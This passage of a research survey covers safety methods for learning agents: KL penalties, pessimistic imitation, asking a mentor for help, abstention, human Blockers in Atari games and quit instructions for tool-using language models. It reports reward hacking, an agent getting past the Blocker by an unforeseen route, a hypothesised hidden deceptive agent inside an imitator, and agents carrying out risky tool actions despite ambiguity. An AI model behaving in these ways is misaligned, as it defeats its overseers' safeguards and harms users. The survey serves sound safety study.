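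Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. It rated the untrained base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent. It rated the 20-nat agent more complex or unpredictable than the base model in only 4 per cent.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent commit to any behaviour that the base policy shows in at least one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps responding to a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. If they are right, the agent's behaviour differed more from that of the people who wrote the training text than from that of the model that predicts them.

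They also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average per token can therefore be low even when behaviour has changed completely, so they advise developers to track the total divergence.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small budget to push a predictor into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not show that maximising reward tends to make behaviour simple, which the theorem relies on. The conversation also did not depend on any unprecedented event, and the reward was a crude one that nobody would want an agent to maximise.

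### Penalties in later experiments

Later results on the penalty are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to get high scores from a judge, which was another language model, using penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. At every weight, a stronger judge found similar amounts of *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

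*GARDO* (2025) reports a better result for image generators, where the penalty prevents reward hacking but often slows learning and makes the generator less likely to find new kinds of good image. It proposes varying the penalty according to uncertainty instead of applying it everywhere. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) identifies another drawback. Once a model trained with the penalty is close to its optimum, making bad outputs rarer somewhat lowers its average return.

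*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty with one that favours policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. This did better in a range of language-model experiments. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that sensitivity to parameters is not the same as correctness, and that the Kullback–Leibler penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

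A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* thinks the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, where it keeps a model from writing gibberish, and does little to constrain long-term plans. A model could write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. This intuition is untested, but it agrees with the advice to count total divergence, since a harmful plan may consist almost entirely of ordinary sentences.

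None of these works tests the theorem's prediction about unprecedented events, but they weaken the case for relying on the penalty as a safeguard even in familiar situations.

### Measuring the penalty from a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the Bayesian predictor with the imitator that assigns each action its lowest credible probability. As long as the mentor's true policy is credible, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. Because the divergence calculation divides by this probability, a lower value gives a larger divergence. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so limiting the first also limits the second.

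In the bottle example, the lowest probabilities were 0.7 for the shelf and 0.1 for the drain. If model A is correct, always shelving has a divergence of 0.11 nats from the mentor and 0.36 from the imitator, while always pouring has a divergence of 2.3 nats from both. In the fuse box example, a single credible mentor-model that gives spraying a probability of zero makes spraying's divergence from the imitator infinite. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change of principle, from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

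One drawback is that a false mentor-model can block a useful action as easily as a harmful one. If the credible models together rule out every action, no policy has a finite divergence from all of them, so the agent must refuse to act and, ideally, ask for help. These requests become rarer, as the imitator's do, but a human has to remain available.

A more immediate obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator, or approximate it faithfully, for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on their remedy. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might stand in for the credible set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant hypothesis.

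The remedy also does not specify how large the budget should be. Even when the budget is measured from the mentor's true policy, 10 nats lets an agent take an action about half the time that the mentor would take only once in a billion times. The only actions ruled out at every budget are those the mentor would never take.

### The ceiling on performance

One reader of the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the proposal works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another answered that where people can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third thought that rewards can be extrapolated further than behaviour, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it.

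The ceiling on performance is slightly higher than the first objection implies. An agent allowed to diverge from the mentor by 10 nats can always perform as well as the mentor does on the best one in 22,000 occasions. Cohen and colleagues claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". A cure that depends on a long series of steps, each of which a human would hardly ever take, would still exceed the divergence limit.

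A low ceiling may be worth accepting for some purposes. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans would let humanity die out if they had such control. An imitator that did both would be easy to distinguish from a human, and it is trained to be indistinguishable from one.

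Cohen and Hutter reply to six counter-arguments. One, from Krueger, is that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator may learn the first. They answer that no human has ever planned so optimally as to take over the world to make sure of success, so the two can be distinguished from the data. A hypothesis that people behave in the usual human way in most situations and optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated.

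The theorem about the penalty depends on hypotheses of that kind, but the two positions are compatible. If such a hypothesis takes 30 extra bits to describe, an imitator that samples from its predictions follows it about once in a billion times, whereas an agent that maximises reward looks for it and follows it. The danger comes from adding the reward, which is a reason to regard pure imitation as the safer default.

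Another objection is that training might produce a hidden agent inside the imitator, which copies humans until deployment and then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training, such an agent would only approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts humans, so further training should remove or repurpose it. They concede that this argument is not conclusive. If they are wrong, the imitator that asks for help still offers some protection, because a treacherous model of the mentor cannot cause an action by itself while the true model is credible. Their case also covers only extinction, and an imitator could still do any harm that people do.

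Some designs aim to outperform the mentor. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) rewards an imitator for exploring where it is uncertain, so its best policy is no longer the expert's. In an environment with traps, this exploration brings back the risks of learning by trial and error. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent can also outperform its mentors without staying close to them, within the limits of its safety theorem.

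## Asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar

The imitator described above asks for help when its hypotheses about the mentor disagree, so it has to keep a probability for every hypothesis. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) follows a simpler rule. It asks when the current situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor act, so it needs no world-models and no description of catastrophe.

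### Multiplying the chances of survival

At each step, the agent observes its situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, whose action it then takes. An action's payoff is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs from all the steps is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which the agent tries to maximize.

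Most learning theory adds payoffs up instead, and the sum can be high even when a catastrophe is likely. Suppose the household robot has a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps. Its average payoff is nearly perfect, but the product, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, is about 0.37, so it has a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without one, it needs a payoff of about 0.99999 at each step.

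Learning theory usually aims for an average regret per step that goes to zero, which is too weak here. An agent that runs a 1/T risk of catastrophe at each of T steps meets that target, yet it survives only about 37 per cent of the time, however large T is. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's, and they want this total to approach zero as T grows. This is possible even though extra steps can only add risk, because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful at every step when T is larger.

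Low regret is reassuring only if the mentor is nearly always safe. If the mentor causes a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, an agent with zero regret does too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use such a system.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Since the payoffs cannot influence what the agent does, a guarantee for the agent holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions. Nobody has to specify which catastrophes the payoffs describe, so the guarantee can cover dangers the designers never thought of.

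### What was safe nearby is nearly as safe here

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by a list of n numbers and assume *local generalisation*: what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe here as what the mentor would do here. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, then

difference in payoff at x between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′ ≤ L × distance from x to x′

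where L is a fixed number. Suppose the robot has seen the mentor pour water at 60 °C into a glass jug, and it now has water at 62 °C. If L is 0.0001 per degree, pouring is at most 0.0002 less safe than whatever the mentor would do.

The assumption implies that wherever the mentor switches from one action to another, both are about equally safe. A mentor who stops pouring at 70 °C, well before any jug would crack, satisfies it, but one who pours right up to the temperature at which jugs suddenly crack does not.

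The numbers don't have to be raw measurements. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The risk of cancer is probably similar for both. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would break the assumption, but a better description could place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant earlier situation, and does not need to know this description or L.

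The designers no longer have to list the dangers, but they still have to supply a description of situations and a measure of distance that put dangerous situations far from safe ones. For example, a drain that received bleach ten minutes ago looks like any other drain to the robot's camera. If the mentor has poured ammonia into ordinary drains and the description leaves out what the drain contains, the distance is zero and the robot pours ammonia without asking for help.

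The agent needs some assumption of this kind. Suppose that any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, so that the payoff is 1 for matching the mentor and 0 otherwise. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent then cannot avoid every mistake while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple set.

### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

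Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret that approaches 1 as T grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor was certain to avoid.

The proof uses an environment with two actions, in which each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1. The line is divided into f equal sections, and a coin flip for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls steadily to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. This satisfies local generalisation because the two actions are equally safe at every point where the mentor's choice might change. Asking the mentor about one section gives no information about the others.

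Suppose the agent asks 100 times in a million steps, the line has 10,000 sections, and L is 1. The agent learns the safe action in at most 100 sections, so it has to guess on about 99 per cent of steps, and half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1/40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent makes about 495,000 of them, so its probability of surviving is roughly four in a million.

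The construction works only if the number of sections lies between the number of questions and the number of steps. If there were no more sections than questions, the agent could ask once in each. If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would do so little harm that an agent would survive about 78 per cent of the time even if it always guessed wrong. Plaut and colleagues set the number of sections to the square root of the product of questions and steps, which gives the 10,000 sections in the example.

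The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but an agent that asks often enough can do much better over a fixed period. With 100,000 questions in a million steps, the same formula gives about 316,000 sections. An agent that knew where the sections were would then have about a three in four chance of surviving.

### Learning the mentor's pattern

The mentor in this construction follows coin flips, so there is no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a set of policies that the agent knows and that is not too complex.

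The *VC dimension* of a set of policies measures its richness. It is the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers matches some policy in the set. Suppose the mentor uses solvent on stains older than some cutoff and scrubs the rest, but the robot does not know the cutoff. For a single stain, some cutoffs give "solvent" and others give "scrub". For two stains, no cutoff gives "solvent" for the newer one and "scrub" for the older, so the VC dimension is 1. In the coin-flip construction, every combination is possible, so the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

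A finite VC dimension is enough if situations arrive with some randomness, so that no small group of them is too likely. If an adversary can pick each situation, the set must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor when it learns the right answer after every step. The Littlestone dimension is infinite for cutoffs on a continuous scale, because the adversary can always choose a stain whose age lies in the range that could still contain the cutoff.

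With two actions to choose from, the agent works as follows:

1. It replaces the set of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives every policy on the list the same weight.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a fixed probability. It then slightly lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor.
3. If it does not ask, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes which action that policy proposes.
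4. It looks through its stored examples for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is further away than a set distance r, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer as a new example.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions make mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the agent takes an action that the mentor would not have taken, the mentor must have taken that action in some situation within distance r of the current one, so the mistake lowers the payoff by at most L × r.

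The check depends on the proposed action as well as the situation. The robot asks for help if the drawn policy proposes solvent and the mentor has used solvent only on very different stains, even if the robot has seen the mentor scrub a hundred stains like this one.

These questions also become rarer. When the agent proposes the action the mentor would have taken, the new example lies more than r away from every earlier example with that action, and only a limited number of such points fit into a given space. When the agent proposes a wrong action, the question prevents a mistake, and the random questions keep wrong proposals rare.

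### What the rates amount to

Plaut and colleagues prove bounds that, without constants and logarithms, grow or shrink with the number of steps T as

regret: T^(−1/(2n + 1))

questions: T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2))

The table works these out for a million steps, with L set to 1.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance r beyond which the agent asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
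| Regret factor (mistakes × r) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Steps on which the agent asks | 100,000 | 720,000 |

The number of examples needed to keep every point in an n-dimensional space within distance r of an example grows as 1/rⁿ. In ten dimensions, keeping r at 0.0001 could take 10⁴⁰ examples, so the agent has to tolerate much larger distances. It compensates by asking for help at random on 72 per cent of steps, which reduces its mistakes.

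The regret factors are only part of the bound, not probabilities of catastrophe. The full bound multiplies them by L, the VC or Littlestone dimension, the logarithm of T (about 14 for a million steps) and an unknown constant. The bound also grows when situations arrive less randomly.

The share of steps on which the agent asks for help is the square root of the regret factor, whatever the number of dimensions. With a regret factor of 0.01, for example, the agent asks on 10 per cent of steps. Reaching that regret factor takes a million steps in one dimension and 10⁴² steps in ten.

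When there are more than two actions, Plaut and colleagues run one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would take its action. This multiplies both bounds by the number of actions. With the household robot's twenty actions, the bound in one dimension becomes two million questions in a million steps, so it no longer limits how often the robot asks.

Computation is another obstacle because the list of policies can be very long. In one dimension, over a million steps, it may have to contain 410,000 policies for a VC dimension of 1 and about 10⁵⁶ for a VC dimension of 10. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

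They also give an algorithm for one-dimensional situations, with bounds that contain no hidden constants. It applies when the mentor's choice changes only a few times along the scale, as it does for the cutoff on stains. If L and the length of the scale are both 1, the agent can take a million steps with a regret of at most 0.004 and ask for help at most 158,000 times. This holds even if an adversary chooses every stain. The guarantee is usable, but it requires a person to help with up to one decision in six and covers only situations that a single number can describe.

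### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

The first paper measures only safety, not useful work. It also compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so the comparison leaves out any better situations the mentor would have reached. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended the paper with the open question of whether an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, in an environment with irreversible actions and no second attempt.

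Unlike the guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent and Golden Handcuffs, the performance guarantee in the 2025 follow-up covers traps. This is because regret is measured by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor chooses the door to the rewarding room and the agent chooses the cellar, the agent's regret grows with every later step.

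Plaut and colleagues prove the result through three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. *From constant correction to occasional questions.* They take a predictor that learns the mentor's action after every step and let it learn only on a random share of steps. If it makes at most 5 mistakes with constant correction, it makes at most 50 on average when it asks on 10 per cent of steps.
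2. *From occasional questions to avoiding catastrophe.* They add the distance check. The first paper did this for one particular algorithm, whereas here any sufficiently good predictor will do.
3. *From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.* They leave the algorithm unchanged and prove that if it always avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, it also earns nearly as much reward.

The last reduction works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore define the payoff as, for example, the probability that the next state falls in a particular set of states. The guarantee then limits how much less likely the agent is than the mentor to be in that set. If this gap is at most R at every step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most R per step from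 being in worse states than the mentor, or T × R over T steps. R goes to zero as T grows, so the average loss per step does too.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. Over a million steps in one dimension, that is about 32,000 questions and a loss of about 32,000 out of a possible million in reward. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are barely useful when there are many dimensions, and suggest that starting the agent with recorded examples could improve them considerably.

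The assumptions are demanding. The agent must know a learnable set of policies that contains the mentor's, observe the full state of its environment, and compute distances exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare the last requirement to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, which nobody knows how to build. A mentor must also remain available.

The local generalisation assumption also becomes stricter, because it now covers where actions lead as well as how safe they are. The mentor's action for a similar state must give nearly the same probabilities for the next state as the mentor's action for the current one. Suppose the mentor passes a table on the left when standing slightly left of its centre, and on the right when standing slightly right of it. Both routes are safe, but they lead to different places, so this ordinary behaviour breaks the assumption.

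The version of the theorem that uses VC dimension also requires the next state to be fairly unpredictable. For example, suppose no state can be more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution. Then an environment in which every action has only one possible result can have at most 1,000 reachable states. The version that uses Littlestone dimension avoids this restriction, but it doesn't cover even simple policies such as a cutoff on a continuous scale.

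### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that prove bounds on lost reward in such environments for an agent with outside help. Both assume a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. One of them is Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which the agent can hand any decision to an adviser. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour.

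The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. It may otherwise act at random.

The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does when deciding whether to defer, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still considers possible. If the adviser would never take the action under one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the adviser. For example, using solvent may be best under the drawn hypothesis, but under another, the adviser never uses solvent on this surface. If the adviser uses it, the agent can eliminate the second hypothesis. Once no remaining hypothesis rules out the adviser using solvent there, the agent can use it too.

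One far-fetched hypothesis could make the agent delegate for a very long time, so Kosoy has it discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. The agent might then discard the true hypothesis. With 100 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.0001, the risk of this is at most about 1 per cent.

The threshold also limits how often the agent delegates. Each delegation gives the agent a minimum amount of information on average, and the finite list limits the total it can gain. If the adviser takes the best action at least 10 per cent of the time, the expected number of delegations in this example is at most around 460,000, up to a constant. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of delegations but increase the risk of discarding the truth.

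Kosoy's agent relies on narrower assumptions, but it can do much better than its adviser. Its regret, measured against the best possible policy, approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Plaut and colleagues' agent aims only to match its mentor. It never observes reward, so it cannot discover that the mentor's choices could be improved.

Kosoy's regret bound is informative only when a very large number of future steps matter. With a discount factor γ, roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. The bound shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million steps, but it also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, two actions, an adviser who takes the best action at least 10 per cent of the time and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound stays above 1 until at least 5 × 10¹³ steps matter.

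### When the human has to recognise danger

Kosoy's adviser and the mentor in the work of Plaut and colleagues only have to act safely. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human overseer instead watches an agent learn by trial and error, blocks any action that would be catastrophic, and substitutes a safe one. The agent also receives a penalty for the attempt. After a few hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the overseer's decisions, takes over permanently.

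Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, choosing one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a human oversaw them for 4.5 hours and the Blocker then took over, agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any.

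Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level and collect more points. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think this position looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in those examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

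The death rate was 0.005 per frame without oversight and 0.0001 with the final Blocker, a 50-fold reduction. Even at the lower rate, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

Penalties alone worked less well, because agents that were penalised heavily but not blocked never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because agents forgot what they had learned. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent as its network continued to learn. This is a reason to keep a separate safeguard in place even after an agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

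The amount of human time needed could also become impractical. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe attempted × examples of catastrophes needed

In Pong, a human had to watch the agent for a little over four hours to train the Blocker (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. A human must therefore watch longer to train the Blocker if the agent is safer to begin with.

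The experiments also used only catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, the overseer would have to recognise that an apparently harmless move leads to a loss. Cohen and Hutter pointed out that a mentor has an advantage over an overseer here, because a mentor who plays well and takes over early enough can avoid the loss without identifying the decisive move.

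A mentor who acts only when asked depends on the agent to ask in time. Saunders and colleagues similarly considered saving human time by letting the overseer take a break while the agent stayed in familiar situations. They warned that the algorithm that calls the overseer back must never miss a novel catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues meet this requirement by assuming exact distances and local generalisation, but a real detector would have to meet it in practice.

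## Abstaining and stopping when nobody can be asked, and tests on trained agents

An agent may be unable to rely on a mentor because people reply too slowly or there are too few of them to supervise every agent. Liaw and Plaut (2026) therefore study an agent that has nobody to ask but can always decline to act, in *Learning When Not to Learn*.

### Learning only where mistakes are affordable

At each step, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It sees the reward for acting only when it acts, so it learns nothing by abstaining. Its regret is how much less it earns than it would by making the better choice at every step.

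As in the work on asking for help, a list of n numbers describes each situation. The origin, where all the numbers are zero, represents the conditions in which the agent learned its policy, and distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity. Liaw and Plaut assume that acting earns a positive reward at the origin and that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. They also assume situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution. The agent has to know L as well as the amount of random noise in its rewards and the number of steps T it will run for.

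Suppose the household robot learned a polishing routine on laminate, and x measures how much a surface differs from laminate. The true reward for polishing is 1 − |x|, which the robot does not know. Polishing is worthwhile when x is between −1 and 1, and outside that range the damage grows without limit as |x| increases.

Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every action at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can be ruinous, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

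Caution can't always keep regret low either. For example, the robot might meet 1,000 surfaces, all at a distance of 1,000, with polishing equally likely to earn 1 on every surface or to lose 999 on every surface. A robot that never polishes gives up 1,000 in the good case, and one that polishes even once loses at least 999 in the bad case. Either way, its expected regret is about 500 or more.

Between these extremes, the agent can learn safely as follows:

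1. It abstains whenever the distance from the origin is greater than ln T, apart from a small overlap at the edge.
2. It divides the remaining region into sections of width T^(−1/(n + 2)) and records the average reward it has earned in each.
3. It abstains permanently in a section once

   average reward + margin for chance + L × √n × section width < 0

4. Otherwise it acts.

The last term in the inequality allows for differences within a section. The agent is pessimistic only about the boundary of the permitted region. Inside the region it is optimistic, and acts unless the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. This works because a single mistake there causes a loss of at most about L × ln T, which is small compared with T.

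### How the region of permitted action grows

For the robot, n and L are both 1. The table shows what it may try before it has learned anything.

| Planned steps T | Permitted distance | Section width | Sections | Worst single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1 | about 140 | about 6 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 0.01 | about 2,800 | about 13 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 0.001 | about 41,000 | about 20 |

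The region is larger when the planned number of steps, T, is larger, but during a run it only shrinks, as the robot rules out sections. If the designers do not know T, they can use the standard method of running the algorithm repeatedly and doubling the number of steps each time. Each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the permitted distance. But this growth follows a schedule and does not depend on what the robot has found. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a better algorithm could expand the region around sections where acting has proved beneficial.

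Suppose a run lasts a million steps and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If we set an unspecified constant to 1, the margin for chance is 7.5 divided by the square root of the number of attempts. At x = 5, where polishing loses 4, the robot needs about four attempts to rule out the section, provided its observed average matches the true one. At x = 2, where polishing loses 1, it needs about 58. At x = 1.1 it needs about 6,900 and may never meet that many surfaces in such a narrow section, but each mistake there loses only 0.1.

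Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + σ²) × T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) × (ln T)^(n + 1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ describes the noise. The first part is the cost of learning inside the region. The second comes from the very unfamiliar situations in which the agent always abstains, even if acting would have been fine. It depends heavily on how often such situations arise. If x has a normal distribution with a variance of 5, the robot can expect almost no surfaces beyond 13.8 in a million steps. If x has a standard Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, about 46,000 surfaces lie beyond that distance, and the robot leaves them all alone.

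For any fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero as T grows. However, an agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. With the constant factors set to 1, the first part of the bound stays above T until about 24 million steps in one dimension, and until about 10³⁹⁰ steps in ten dimensions.

In one-dimensional simulations of up to 500,000 steps, the algorithm did much better than this bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut compared it with always acting, always abstaining and a standard algorithm that explores without caution. The standard algorithm did well when acting was always beneficial, and when the reward was 1 − |x| and extreme situations were rare. When the reward was the same but situations followed a Cauchy distribution, which makes extremes more common, the standard algorithm had very large regret, while the cautious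 algorithm learned where to act.

The assumption that abstaining is safe is a strong one. A robot halfway across the kitchen with a pan of hot oil cannot simply stop. Liaw and Plaut also point out that no loss in their model is irreparable in itself, since a long enough run could absorb it. The model has no traps, and designers who plan a longer run accept larger single losses.

### Telling a language model to quit

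A language model that can use tools such as email or online banking can abstain by ending its task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions to quit make such agents safer. They used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, so mistakes harm nobody. In each of its 144 tasks, a well-meaning user leaves something important out of the instructions.

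They ran 12 models under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second told the model it could quit whenever it wanted. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any available action, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to judge, unless another action was definitely safe. This third rule resembles the zero condition that makes Cohen and Hutter's agent defer, except that the language model makes the judgement informally.

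In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without the option to quit, the agent picks the first address and sends the money. With the option, it notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. Under the strict instructions, it stops and asks which address to use.

Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the first and third sets of instructions for six of the models.

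| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the strict instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just giving agents the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a strong tendency to finish their tasks, and that explicit instructions are needed to overcome it.

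The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because it combines proprietary and open models. The six proprietary models lost 0.10 on average. Five of the six open models became slightly more helpful, but they quit at most 8 per cent of their tasks, so quitting can hardly explain the gain. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores could not fall far. Every task contained a deliberate ambiguity, so the experiment does not show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon clear and harmless work.

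### Asking for help in games

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a trained agent can tell when it needs a mentor. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

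The researchers let the agent hand individual moves to an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in varying places. They tried five measures of how uncertain the first agent was about its next action. They also applied Deep SVDD, which learns what normal inputs look like and flags anomalies, to both the screen images and the agent's internal representation of them.

Over 1,000 levels, the agent collected the coin more often with every method than it did alone. But asking at random moments, equally often overall, worked better than all the methods that used action uncertainty and about as well as the anomaly detector. The uncertain agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, while random requests brought in the expert earlier.

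To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly in the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that received the screen image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 per cent) than when it was not (13.4 per cent), and tended to ask near ledges. The agent's internal representation probably does not include the coin, because running right was enough during training. An alarm that uses only this representation therefore cannot respond to a coin in the wrong place.

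*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agent encountered neither the expert nor the test conditions during training. Each method's score was its reward minus a penalty for every step the expert took, averaged over a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, an agent that always used the expert scored about zero.

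No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a preset rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Measures of the agent's confidence in its next action clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Most methods performed far worse than a controller trained with access to the test conditions. Such controllers usually did better when they received the raw observations as well as the agent's internal signals.

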